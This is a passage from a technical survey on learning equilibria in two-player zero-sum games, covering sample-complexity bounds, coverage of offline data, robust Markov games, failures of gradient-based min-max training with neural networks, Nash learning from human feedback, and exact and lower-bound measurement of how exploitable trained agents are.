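Before each game, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits the weights by least squares to the recorded payoffs plus the estimated values of the next states. It makes two estimates, an optimistic one for each player, by adding or subtracting the bonus

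$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi} ,\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{\text{past}}\phi\phi^\top .$$

The bonus is large for combinations of features that rarely occur in the data. For example, if there is only one feature and it had a value of 1 in each of 99 past observations, the bonus is $\beta/10$.

The two estimates give the players different payoff matrices, so the game in each state is no longer zero-sum and a Nash equilibrium may be hard to compute. Xie and colleagues instead use a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over both players' actions from which neither player gains by committing to a fixed action in advance. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time. The equilibrium's value can change abruptly when the payoffs change slightly, which would invalidate the statistical argument, so the algorithm rounds the estimates to a grid before computing the equilibrium.

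Over $T$ steps in games of length $H$, the total duality gap is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, ignoring logarithms. The algorithm also computes upper and lower bounds on the value, and their difference bounds the duality gap of the current policies, up to a small term. It can therefore identify a good pair of policies without computing a best response, and it finds a pair with a gap of $\varepsilon$ within about $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ steps. For ten features, ten steps per game and a gap of 0.1, that is $10^{10}$ steps, regardless of the number of states. The bound is poor for a game that fits in a table. With 100 states and ten actions per player, representing the table takes 10,000 features, and the bound rises to $10^{19}$ steps, about a billion times as many as Nash value iteration needs in the earlier example.

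A simpler version controls only one player. It solves an ordinary zero-sum matrix game in each state, and its total shortfall from the game's value has the same bound against any opponent.

The linear assumption is much stronger than it looks. If moves lead with certainty to $N$ different positions, $d$ must be at least $N$, because the $N$ next-state distributions are linearly independent. Chess would therefore need at least as many features as there are positions that moves can lead to. Assuming only that values are linear would be weaker, but Xie and colleagues' proof needs linear transitions, and they think an efficient algorithm probably needs some such assumption.

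### The exploiter method

Jin, Liu and Yu drop the linear assumption. Their algorithm keeps a confidence set of all functions that still fit the data, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the function in the set that gives the game the highest value, and let the main player use its equilibrium policy.
2. Build a second confidence set, for the payoffs of that policy against a best response. Find the function in it with the lowest value, and let the exploiter play the corresponding response.
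3. Play a game between the two and record it.
4. Remove every function whose squared Bellman error on the data is too far above the smallest error that $\mathcal G$ can achieve.

The value in step 1 is, with high probability, at least the true value of the game, and the value in step 2 is at most what the main player can secure. The difference between them therefore bounds the main player's exploitability, and the algorithm stops once it is small enough. If total payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the number of games needed is of order

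$$\frac{H^2\,d\,\ln(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where $d$ is now the Bellman–Eluder dimension. With $H=10$, $d=50$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\ln|\mathcal F|=\ln|\mathcal G|=50$, this is about 50 million games. Total exploitability over $K$ games grows as $\sqrt K$. The guarantee covers only the main player, so the other player's policy requires a second run with the roles reversed.

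Jin, Liu and Yu took the idea of an exploiter from the StarCraft program AlphaStar, and it solves a problem that one-player learning doesn't have. Earlier methods made both players optimistic at once, which can be impossible. Suppose seven payoff matrices for rock-paper-scissors still fit the data: the true one and six others that each exaggerate a single win or loss by 0.1. The earlier methods look for two policies that are best responses to each other when each player also picks the matrix most favourable to itself. Because each matrix exaggerates only one outcome, a player always does better by choosing a single action than by mixing. But no two single actions are best responses to each other, so the pair doesn't exist. In a table or a linear game, the earlier methods can avoid this problem by combining all the exaggerations into one matrix. An exploiter avoids it because it only has to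 respond to a policy that is already fixed.

### Few games, but an impossible search

Steps 1 and 2 require finding the best function in a confidence set. Checking whether a function belongs to the set requires solving a matrix game at every recorded next state and then finding the best fit in $\mathcal G$ for every step of the game. In the example, $\mathcal F$ contains about $5\times10^{21}$ functions, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 160,000 years. A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings.

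Jin, Liu and Yu describe their algorithm as computationally inefficient. There might be a method that avoids checking every function, but they note that the problem is open even with one player. The theorem therefore shows that the data would contain enough information to find a good policy, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. Training a main network and an exploiter network by gradient descent resembles the algorithm, but it may stop at a function far from the optimum that the proof requires, so the bound no longer applies. For linear games, by contrast, Xie and colleagues' least-squares fits and linear programs are routine computations.

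In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Zhou and Wei (2026) also credit Huang and co-authors (2022) with a guarantee for general function classes in zero-sum games.

### What a dataset has to cover

All these algorithms choose which games to play. A learner given a fixed dataset can't fill the gaps in it, and those gaps are more harmful when there is an opponent. With one player, recordings of a good policy are enough to copy it and earn about the same payoff, but with two players the recorded payoff also depends on how the opponent happened to play.

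For example, suppose a matrix game has these payoffs, one of which is unknown:

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 0 | 1 |
| Row plays second action | −1 | ? |

Both players' first actions form an equilibrium whatever the missing number is. But if the data contained only the 0, the top-right payoff could be −1, and the column player would then do better to switch. To confirm the equilibrium, the data must include each player's equilibrium action against every action of the other, which is three of the four cells here and 19 of 100 when each player has ten actions. It doesn't need to include cells where both players deviate.

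Freihaut and colleagues measure coverage for learners that imitate recorded equilibrium play without seeing payoffs. One player keeps to the recorded equilibrium while the other plays a best response to some policy, and they divide how often each state then occurs by how often it occurs in the data. The largest ratio is the coefficient $C_{\max}$. In their three-state game, this maximum takes in the guessing game because entering it can be a best response to a poor imitation. If players enter the guessing game in 1% of the recordings, $C_{\max}$ is 100, and if they never enter it, $C_{\max}$ is infinite.

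In the worst case, any method limited to the recordings needs on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recordings. Copying the recorded actions succeeds with about $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to factors that depend on the size of the game. Recordings that cover only the best responses to the equilibrium policy aren't enough. A learner that can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers and doesn't rely on a coverage assumption.

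Function approximation can make coverage easier. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ratio of state frequencies with a measure of whether the data cover the relevant combinations of features. Suppose the recordings contain the feature vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally often. A new state with features $(0.6,0.8)$ makes the state-by-state coefficient infinite, but the feature-level coefficient is only $\sqrt2$. The features still have to distinguish states that need different play. If every state had the same features, coverage would be perfect, but the learner would have to act the same way everywhere. If payoffs and transitions are linear once averaged over the recorded opponent's policy, and the recorded equilibrium meets a further condition, copying reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with a number of recordings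 proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$ times the square of the feature-level coefficient.

### Games whose rules are uncertain

An equilibrium policy's guarantee holds only for the game as modelled. Robust Markov games relax this restriction by letting the transition probabilities vary within a set around the estimated ones and judging each policy by its worst case over that set. Suppose the next state is worth 10 to the row player with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If up to 0.1 of the probability can move (a total-variation distance of 0.1), the row player's worst-case expected value is 8 instead of 9.

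Zhou and Wei study the zero-sum version, in which the column player tries to minimize the row player's payoff and the uncertain transitions are also assumed to be the worst ones for the row player. If each player instead guarded against its own worst case, the row player in the example would assume it receives 8 and the column player would assume it pays 10, so the game would no longer be zero-sum.

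Zhou and Wei's general theorem assumes a robust form of completeness and that the learner can estimate the worst-case transitions from ordinary play. It also assumes that the data cover every state the worst case would visit, up to a constant factor. To improve coverage, the learner replaces one player with a best response in a fraction $p$ of games. The theorem also assumes limits on the estimation errors, which Zhou and Wei prove for special cases, including linear games with total-variation uncertainty. Total regret over $K$ games then grows as $\sqrt K$ if coverage doesn't depend on $p$, and as $K^{2/3}$ if coverage comes only from the best-response games.

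This regret compares the value of the game with what the two learned policies earn against each other, so it is a poor measure of exploitability. In the running example, two uniform policies earn the row player more than the value, so the regret is negative although the duality gap is 0.5. Zhou and Wei say that their bound doesn't certify a Nash equilibrium. In their experiments, removing the best-response games raised the average return from 0.239 to 0.288 but also raised a proxy for the gap from 0.007 to 0.064, with large variation between runs.

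Two other papers from 2026 cover games with any number of players and any payoffs, but their methods reach other kinds of equilibrium. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) gives each player its own features and its own set of possible transitions. Its method requires only the estimated game to be linear, avoids sample sizes that grow exponentially with the number of players, and reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum matrix game, each player's part of such an equilibrium is a Nash policy. This result fails here because each player guards against a different worst case, so the payoffs no longer sum to zero.

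*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) uses a quantal response equilibrium for players who also dislike risk. Its policies change smoothly with the estimated payoffs, whereas Nash policies can jump. If one row's estimated payoff moves from 0.01 above another's to 0.01 below it, the Nash policy switches entirely from the first row to the second. A quantal response with temperature 0.1 lowers the first row's probability only from 0.525 to 0.475. In a zero-sum game, the jump does little harm because payoff errors of at most $\delta$ add at most $2\delta$ to exploitability. In other games, it can leave the players using policies from different equilibria.

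| Work | Rate, ignoring logarithms | What the learner approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Wei | Regret $\sqrt K$ to $K^{2/3}$ in linear games | A payoff no worse than the robust value |
| Gai and Shi | $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples from a simulator | Robust coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Gonzales and colleagues | Regret $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$, times factors that depend on the players' risk aversion and rationality, plus solver errors in every game | Risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium |

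With $H=d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Gai and Shi's bound is $10^{16}$ samples.

### Which assumptions could be checked for a real network?

One requirement is that the policies chosen at a position be close to an equilibrium of the matrix game defined by the network's estimates. This is easy to check, because a linear program can solve that game and show how far the policies are from equilibrium.

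An engineer can test completeness in a simulator but cannot confirm it. The test is to replay the same position and actions many times, average the payoff plus the network's value for the next position, and train a second network to predict these averages. A large error on new positions refutes the assumption, but a small error supports it only for the network and positions tested, whereas the theorem needs it to hold for every function in the class and every position. The error also has to be very small, because Jin, Liu and Yu's guarantee worsens by about $H\sqrt d$ times the errors in realisability and completeness. With $H=10$ and $d=50$ the multiplier is about 71, so an error of 0.0014 adds about 0.1 to the bound on exploitability.

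Realisability is harder to test because the true values are unknown in any game that is too large to solve. An engineer could compare the network's values with exact ones in endgames small enough to solve, but the results would be weak evidence of its accuracy in the rest of the game.

The Bellman–Eluder dimension depends on all the functions a network could compute, so experiments can only show that it is at least a certain size. One reason to expect it to be large is that a single hidden unit can respond to inputs close to one direction and output zero otherwise, and the number of such non-overlapping regions grows exponentially with the input dimension. A class of networks can therefore behave like the player with a million actions.

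Coverage can be checked only in part. If the network's last hidden layer serves as the features, an engineer can compute $\Lambda$ from the data and use it to measure how well the data cover any particular opponent's play. Training an exploiter and running it against the policy reveals some states the data should contain, but a stronger exploiter may reach different ones.

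## What goes wrong when the policy is a neural network?

The algorithms with guarantees for large games search a class of functions for the best candidate. Neural network training instead takes small steps along the gradient of the payoff with respect to the weights. In a matrix game, gradient steps can converge because each player's expected payoff is linear in its action probabilities. This makes the game convex-concave, meaning the payoff is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's.

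The payoff is usually neither convex nor concave in the network's weights. Suppose the row player in the running example has a network with one weight $\theta$ and plays its first row with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Against the first column it earns $3p-1$, which is convex in $\theta$ when $\theta$ is negative and concave when $\theta$ is positive. The minimax theorem therefore doesn't apply to the weights.

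### When no equilibrium exists

In this small case, two players with such networks can still represent the equilibrium, because setting both weights to about −0.41 gives the equilibrium probabilities of 0.4. But an equilibrium in weights may not exist when a network can't produce every mixture of its policies.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example of the payoff $(x-y)^2$, where one player chooses $x$ between 0 and 1 to minimise it and the other chooses $y$ between 0 and 1 to maximise it. The players can be pictured as a pursuer at $x$ and an evader at $y$ on a short road, each a network that outputs one position. If the pursuer moves first, the evader goes to the farther end, so the pursuer's best choice is the middle and the payoff is 0.25. If the evader moves first, the pursuer goes to the same spot and the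 payoff is 0. No pair of positions is an equilibrium, because the pursuer does better by moving to the evader's position whenever they are apart, and the evader does better by moving away whenever they are together. The duality gap of any pair is at least 0.25, so training cannot bring it to zero.

An evader that picks one of the two ends at random secures 0.25 on average. This policy and a pursuer in the middle form an equilibrium in mixed policies, but a network with a single fixed output can't randomize like this evader.

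Networks that output probabilities can have a similar problem. Suppose one weight $w$ sets the log-odds of an action to $w$ in one state and $2w$ in another. With $w=0$, the action has probability 0.5 in both states, and with $w=2$, it has probability 0.88 in the first and 0.98 in the second. The averages are 0.69 and 0.74, but no single weight gives both, because the weight that gives 0.69 in the first state gives 0.83 in the second. Drawing one of several stored networks at random restores the missing mixtures but requires the additional memory described earlier.

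### Solutions that depend on who moves first

If the order of play matters, one option is to fix it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other best-responds to that commitment. When the minimising player moves first, it chooses $x$ to minimise

$$\phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y) .$$

In the pursuit game, the pursuer stands in the middle and the evader goes to either end. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argue in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that this kind of solution, in which one player moves first and the other responds, is the appropriate target for most machine-learning applications. In adversarial training, for example, a developer picks a classifier and an attacker then picks the noise that harms it most.

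A Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever the payoff is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. It also keeps a form of the security guarantee: the first player concedes at most $\phi(x)$ to any opponent that the second player's network can represent. But finding one is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues define a local version. For a small radius $\epsilon$, let

$$g_\epsilon(x)=\max_{\|y-y^*\|\le\epsilon} f(x,y) .$$

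The pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is a local minimax point if $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*,\cdot)$ and $x^*$ is a local minimum of $g_\epsilon$ for every small enough $\epsilon$. For a local Nash equilibrium, $x^*$ must instead be a local minimum of $f(\cdot,y^*)$.

In Jin and colleagues' example $f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$, the point $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. If $y$ stays at 0, the minimising player gains by moving $x$ away from 0, since the payoff becomes $-x^2$. But if the maximising player responds with its best reply, $y=2.5x$, the payoff rises to $5.25x^2$, which is worse for the minimising player than staying at 0.

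Local minimax points don't always exist either, and a Stackelberg solution may not be a local minimax point. An example is the game with payoff $f(x,y)=0.2xy-\cos y$, with $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The minimising player's best choice is $x=0$, and the best replies are $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. If the opponent plays $\pi$, a gradient step lowers $x$, but any lower $x$ makes $-\pi$ a better reply than $\pi$ and raises the payoff above its value at $x=0$. The gradient in $x$ is nonzero at both replies, so a method that stops only where both players' gradients vanish can't stop at this solution.

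### Cycles and false equilibria

Some training failures appear even when the underlying game is an ordinary matrix game. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study payoffs of the form $F(\theta)^\top U\,G(\varphi)$, where $U$ is a payoff matrix and the smooth functions $F$ and $G$ map the players' weights, $\theta$ and $\varphi$, to mixed policies.

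In the running example, let $q$ be the column player's probability of its first column, also set by one weight. If both players follow their gradients in continuous time, then

$$\dot p=p^2(1-p)^2(5q-2),\qquad \dot q=-q^2(1-q)^2(5p-2) .$$

From the uniform start, $p$ swings between about 0.28 and 0.54 forever, almost the same range as under multiplicative weights. Flokas and colleagues prove that such orbits are periodic in every game with two actions per player and a single equilibrium that mixes both actions, provided each player's gradient path passes through its equilibrium probability. The time averages of $p$ and $q$ still converge to equilibrium.

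With more actions, they prove Poincaré recurrence when each action is controlled by its own weight and a sigmoid function like the one for $p$ above. In discrete time, a quantity that is constant along the continuous orbits can't decrease, so players with sigmoid functions never reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

Training a network can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose the row player's network has a local peak at $p=0.3$, so every small change to its weights lowers $p$, and the column player's network has a local peak at $q=0.8$. The row player would gain by raising $p$ against $q=0.8$, and the column player would gain by raising $q$ against $p=0.3$, but neither can do so with a small change to its weights. Both gradients are zero, and training from nearby weights leads back to the same point. Yet a best-responding column player would hold the row player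 to −0.1, and a best-responding row player would earn 1.4, so the duality gap is 1.5.

Flokas and colleagues prove that, in some games, training converges to a false equilibrium of this kind from a set of starting weights with positive volume. This holds in both continuous and discrete time. The point in the example is a local Nash equilibrium in the weights, and therefore also a local minimax point. Local optimality alone does not protect against an opponent whose weights are far from the training partner's.

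### Attractors with no solution inside

Extragradient and optimistic updates converge in the game $xy$, where plain gradient steps spiral outwards. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that a tiny change to the game can remove this advantage. One version of their example is

$$f(x,y)=xy+0.01\left(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\right) ,$$

with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising. The only point where both gradients vanish is $(0,0)$. The extra term pushes $y$ outwards when it is between −1 and 1 and pulls it inwards beyond that. Along a circle of radius $r$, the two effects balance when $r^2=4/3$, and the players settle on a cycle near that circle.

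Near the centre, each extragradient step of size $\eta$ reduces the squared distance to the centre by a fraction of about $\eta^2$, while the extra term increases it by a fraction of about $0.01\eta$. The iterates therefore move inward only while the step size is above about 0.01. Step sizes are often shrunk during training to average out noise, and they eventually fall below that threshold. The minimising player's best choice is $x=0$, which concedes at most 0.0025, whereas at the far point of the cycle a best-responding opponent could take about 4.3.

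The general theorem covers simultaneous and alternating gradient steps, extragradient, optimistic and proximal methods, and schemes that give one player a fixed number of extra updates. It assumes that:

- the players' weights are unbounded, and the payoff and its gradient change at a bounded rate;
- far from the origin, the gradient field has no outward component;
- gradient noise averages to zero and has finite variance;
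- the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

Under these conditions, all these methods eventually follow the same continuous-time flow. If the flow has an attracting cycle and training starts close enough to it with small enough steps, the method converges to the cycle with probability as close to 1 as desired.

In a second example by Hsieh and colleagues, a stable solution exists, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and pushes approaching players towards another cycle farther out. Adam, an adaptive optimiser widely used for neural networks, failed on both examples. Both are two-variable polynomials, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training. They also caution against treating such cycles as the main cause of failure there.

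### How hard is it to find a local solution?

A better algorithm might avoid all of these problems. Daskalakis and colleagues asked how much computation it takes to find a point where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving its weights a distance of at most $\delta$. They assume the payoff changes at a rate of at most $G$ and its gradient at a rate of at most $L$.

If $\delta$ is below $\varepsilon/G$, every point is a solution. If $\delta$ is larger but still below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, a solution always exists. If $\delta$ is comparable to the size of the whole region, there may be no solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. With $G=L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first two thresholds are 0.01 and about 0.14.

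Even when a solution must exist, finding one is PPAD-complete once $\delta$ reaches $\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$, or 0.1 in the example. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with general payoffs. Daskalakis and colleagues proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that algorithms that can only query the payoff and its gradient need a number of queries exponential in at least one of $1/\varepsilon$, $L$, $G$ and the number of variables. By contrast, finding a local minimum of a single function with values between −1 and 1 takes on the order of $L/\varepsilon$ queries, or about 100 here.

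When a learner minimises a single function, every improving move lowers the function's value, so the learner can't return to where it started. In a zero-sum game, one player's improving moves raise the payoff and the other's lower it, so a sequence of improving moves can form a loop.

The 2020 hardness result relied on joint constraints, where one player's choice restricts what the other may do. Two separately parameterised networks don't constrain each other in this way, so the result doesn't cover them. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that if the two players face different joint constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is bilinear.

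In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved PPAD-hardness for the open case, where each variable can take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. This resembles a cap on the size of each weight. Earlier proofs used a constraint linking the players' variables to keep $x$ close to $y$. Without that constraint, the payoff can't just reward one player for copying the other, because in a zero-sum game it would then reward the other for moving away. They instead build a payoff that contains two hard problems. If $x$ and $y$ are far apart where the construction requires it, the solution solves one of the problems, and if they are close together, it solves the other.

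No polynomial-time algorithm can find approximate local solutions for every smooth payoff unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. The hard payoffs are artificial, so particular families of games with neural network policies could still be easy.

### Making the second player much faster

One positive result concerns where gradient methods can settle. Suppose the minimising player moves first and takes steps $\gamma$ times smaller than the maximising player's. For the earlier payoff $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, the continuous-time dynamics are

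$$\dot x=\frac{2x-5y}{\gamma},\qquad \dot y=5x-2y .$$

When $\gamma=1$, the players orbit $(0,0)$, or spiral away from it if they take discrete steps. They converge to $(0,0)$ for any larger $\gamma$, because the maximising player then responds quickly enough to make the other's deviations unprofitable. If the first term were $-6x^2$, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 6, and other payoffs need still larger values, so no single $\gamma$ is large enough for every payoff.

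Jin and colleagues proved that as the ratio tends to infinity, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, except for degenerate points where the payoff has no curvature in some direction of $y$. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden unit's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The payoff is flat along that direction, so a stationary point with an active hidden unit is degenerate, and the theorem doesn't show that it is a local minimax point. The theorem also doesn't rule out cycles or give a rate of convergence.

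Jin and colleagues prove a stronger result for the case where the second player finds an almost exact best response before every step of the first. Gradient descent then approaches a stationary point of $\phi$, and the expected squared gradient norm of a smoothed version of $\phi$ falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to the error in the best responses. But finding a global best response in the weights of a network is itself hard, and a stationary point of $\phi$ need not be its minimum.

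### Games that are convex underneath

The hidden games that Flokas and colleagues studied also suggest a remedy. In a hidden convex-concave game, the payoff is convex-concave in the networks' outputs, even though it isn't in their weights. The learner can then choose its weight updates so that the outputs move as they would in a table. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs $F(\theta)$ with respect to the weights, and let $g$ be the gradient of the payoff with respect to the outputs. A maximising player that uses

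$$\dot\theta=J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}g$$

moves its outputs at the rate $\dot F=J\dot\theta=g$. In the running example, this removes the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ and leaves $\dot p=5q-2$, the ordinary gradient in the matrix game. Convergence results for small gradient steps then carry over, as long as the derivatives don't vanish. The players still cycle if the game has no penalty, but they converge if the penalty makes it strongly monotone.

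The calculation requires $JJ^\top$ to be invertible, so the weights must be able to change each output independently. It also takes a lot of computation. A policy for a million positions with ten actions each has ten million outputs, so $JJ^\top$ would have $10^{14}$ entries.

Ordinary gradient steps can also work if $J$ stays well conditioned. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) uses the fact that hidden strong convexity implies a two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, each player's squared gradient norm is at least a fixed multiple of what the player could gain by best-responding. A player whose gradient is zero is therefore already playing a best response, which rules out false equilibria like the one at $p=0.3$.

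That multiple is proportional to the square of the smallest singular value of $J$, which measures how much the weights affect the outputs in the direction they affect least. In the one-weight example, $J$ is $p(1-p)$. Its square is about 640 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$, so the guarantee weakens as the policy becomes more deterministic.

### Very wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that this singular value stays away from zero throughout training if the networks are wide enough. Their theorem applies when both players are two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, trained on $n$ fixed, well-spread inputs of dimension $d$. The payoff must consist of a term bilinear in the networks' outputs and a strongly convex penalty for each player, and the game must have a saddle point. The initial weights are independent Gaussians, and the product of the two layers'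 standard deviations can be at most of order $1/\sqrt{d\cdot\text{width}}$. The players update alternately with fixed step sizes, because simultaneous updates can diverge in these games.

The number of hidden units must be at least of order

$$\frac{\mu^2n^3}{d} ,$$

ignoring logarithms, where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. With high probability, training then converges to the saddle point at a linear rate. For 1,000 inputs of dimension 100 and $\mu=1$, this is ten million hidden units, and for a million inputs it is $10^{16}$. Comparable results for training a single network need a width proportional to $n$ instead of $n^3$.

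The proof shows that the weights hardly move. At initialisation, the derivatives are well conditioned with high probability, and they stay that way within some distance $R$ of the starting weights. Within that distance, a weighted sum of the players' errors shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the step lengths form a geometric series with a finite total. If the network is wide enough, the initial error is so small that this total is less than $R$, and the weights stay within $R$ throughout training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that the players therefore start fairly close to equilibrium.

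The step sizes are again very unequal. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most 1 and both players' Polyak–Łojasiewicz constants are 0.1, one player's steps are 1,800 times as large as the other's.

Gaussian initialisation is close to common practice, but most game-playing networks are deep and much narrower than the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of inputs, whereas in a game with states the players' policies determine which states they see. The theorem's networks have a linear last layer, so their outputs aren't constrained to be probabilities. Adding the usual softmax layer changes the map from weights to policies, and the theorem doesn't cover the new map.

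The same paper has a related result for games in which the players choose the inputs to fixed, random networks, as in some adversarial attacks. In these games, the hidden layer needs to be only about 256 times as wide as the larger of the input and output layers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers have applied learning rules with proofs to large networks when training language models. They often train a model by fitting scores to responses based on human comparisons of pairs, then rewarding high scores. A score can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. A model that always gives the same response then loses 80% of comparisons with one of the others, while a model that picks each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any policy.

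*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats learning from human preferences as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer that response to the other one. The payoffs add to 1, and the target is a Nash equilibrium. The paper penalises moving away from the initial model, which makes the equilibrium unique, and proposes a mirror-descent rule called Nash-MD. Under this rule, the learner plays against a geometric mixture of its current policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\mu$, proportional to $\pi^{1-\beta}\mu^{\beta}$. For example, if $\pi$ gives two responses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, $\mu$ gives them 0.5 each, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the opponent uses 0.75 and 0.25. In the tabular setting, the current policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

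A table would need a separate probability for every response to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The paper therefore trains language models with policy-gradient algorithms that it describes as inspired by the tabular ones, and tests them on text summarisation. Several steps on which a mirror-descent proof relies are then lost:

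| In the tabular setting | With a language model |
|---|---|
| The learner can represent the penalised game's only equilibrium | The network may be unable to represent it, and training can stop at other stationary points |
| Each update finds the exact maximum for every prompt separately | Gradient steps change shared weights, so a better answer to one prompt can make another worse |
| The learner knows how often each response would beat the opponent | It estimates this from a sample of responses |
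| The opponent is the exact mixture of two policies | Mixing the two models' probabilities one token at a time gives a different distribution over whole responses |

The most important loss is the exact update, which in a mirror-descent proof brings the policy closer to equilibrium by a known amount each round. A gradient step on shared weights has no such bound. The Nash-EMA variant uses a moving average of past weights, which isn't the average of the past policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the theory also assumes a known preference model. With a fitted model, even an exact equilibrium is an equilibrium only of the fitted preferences.

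*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recovers part of the theory for parameterized policies. It proves that under self-play with policy gradients, the current policy converges with high probability. Because the analysis also shows that the method's stability may be limited, the paper combines the updates with the proximal point method, which repeatedly recentres a penalty, and proves that this version converges too. Its language model experiments use Nash Prox, a more practical variant of the algorithm in the proof.

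## How close to equilibrium are trained deep agents?

Few theorems cover neural networks trained on games, so researchers have to measure how close each agent is to equilibrium. They can measure this exactly in games small enough for a computer to go through every situation. In larger games they can only look for an opponent that beats the agent, and in Go they found one that beats a program far stronger than any human.

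### Exact measurement

To compute a best response to a fixed policy in a game with hidden information, a program weights each possible ending by the probability that chance and the fixed policy make the moves that lead to it. It then works backwards through the other player's information sets, picking the action with the highest weighted payoff in each.

Measuring exploitability exactly requires going through every ending of a game, which takes a lot of computation, so most tests of deep methods have used tiny games, usually Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) lists the games in which earlier papers measured exploitability exactly, and the largest has 24,576 information sets. A network can visit each of these many times during training, so such games mainly test numerical precision.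 In a large game, a network must also play well in situations it did not encounter in training.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in games with millions of information sets, usually in under two minutes. They define exploitability as half the duality gap, or equivalently the average payoff to a best-responding opponent that plays each role half the time. Alternating roles gives neither player an advantage, so the combined game has a value of zero and exploitability can be measured without knowing the value of the original game. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no draws, an exploitability of 0.2 means that a best-responding opponent wins 60% of games.

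### Trained opponents give a lower bound

In a larger game, researchers can freeze the agent and train an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The opponent can't earn more than a best response would, so its payoff is a lower bound on exploitability. If the opponent wins often, the agent is exploitable, but a low win rate doesn't rule out exploitability because a better-trained opponent might still win.

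Opponents trained to exploit an agent can fall short of a best response and so understate how exploitable the agent is. *NashDreamer* trained ten opponents against each agent, with different random seeds, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Each opponent's payoff is a lower bound on the best response's payoff, so the highest of the ten is a better estimate than their average. For one method in the card game Goofspiel, the opponents of two of the ten trained agents earned less on average than those agents' own training partners did. A best response can't do worse than a training partner, so these opponents needed more training. The same comparison would miss opponents that earned more than the training partners but still less than a best response.

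### What the deep methods inherit from theory

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, trains one network to best-respond to the opponent and a second to imitate the first one's average behaviour. In the settings Rudolph and colleagues started from, each player uses the best-response network 10% of the time and the average network otherwise, so each mostly faces the other's average policy, as in fictitious play. Robinson's convergence theorem requires exact best responses and exact averages, which trained networks do not provide.

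Fictitious play is also slow, even with exact best responses. When Rudolph and colleagues ran it this way for 512 iterations, its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of their games. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) that gives old regrets less weight reached about 0.001 or less in the same number of iterations.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO; Lanctot et al., 2017) builds a population of policies. At each iteration, it computes an equilibrium of the matrix game in which each player picks a policy from the population. It then trains a best response to that equilibrium and adds it to the population. Suppose the population in rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The best response is paper, and the equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time. The best response to that is scissors, and with all three policies the equilibrium is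 to mix evenly. Until scissors was added, the population's equilibrium was maximally exploitable.

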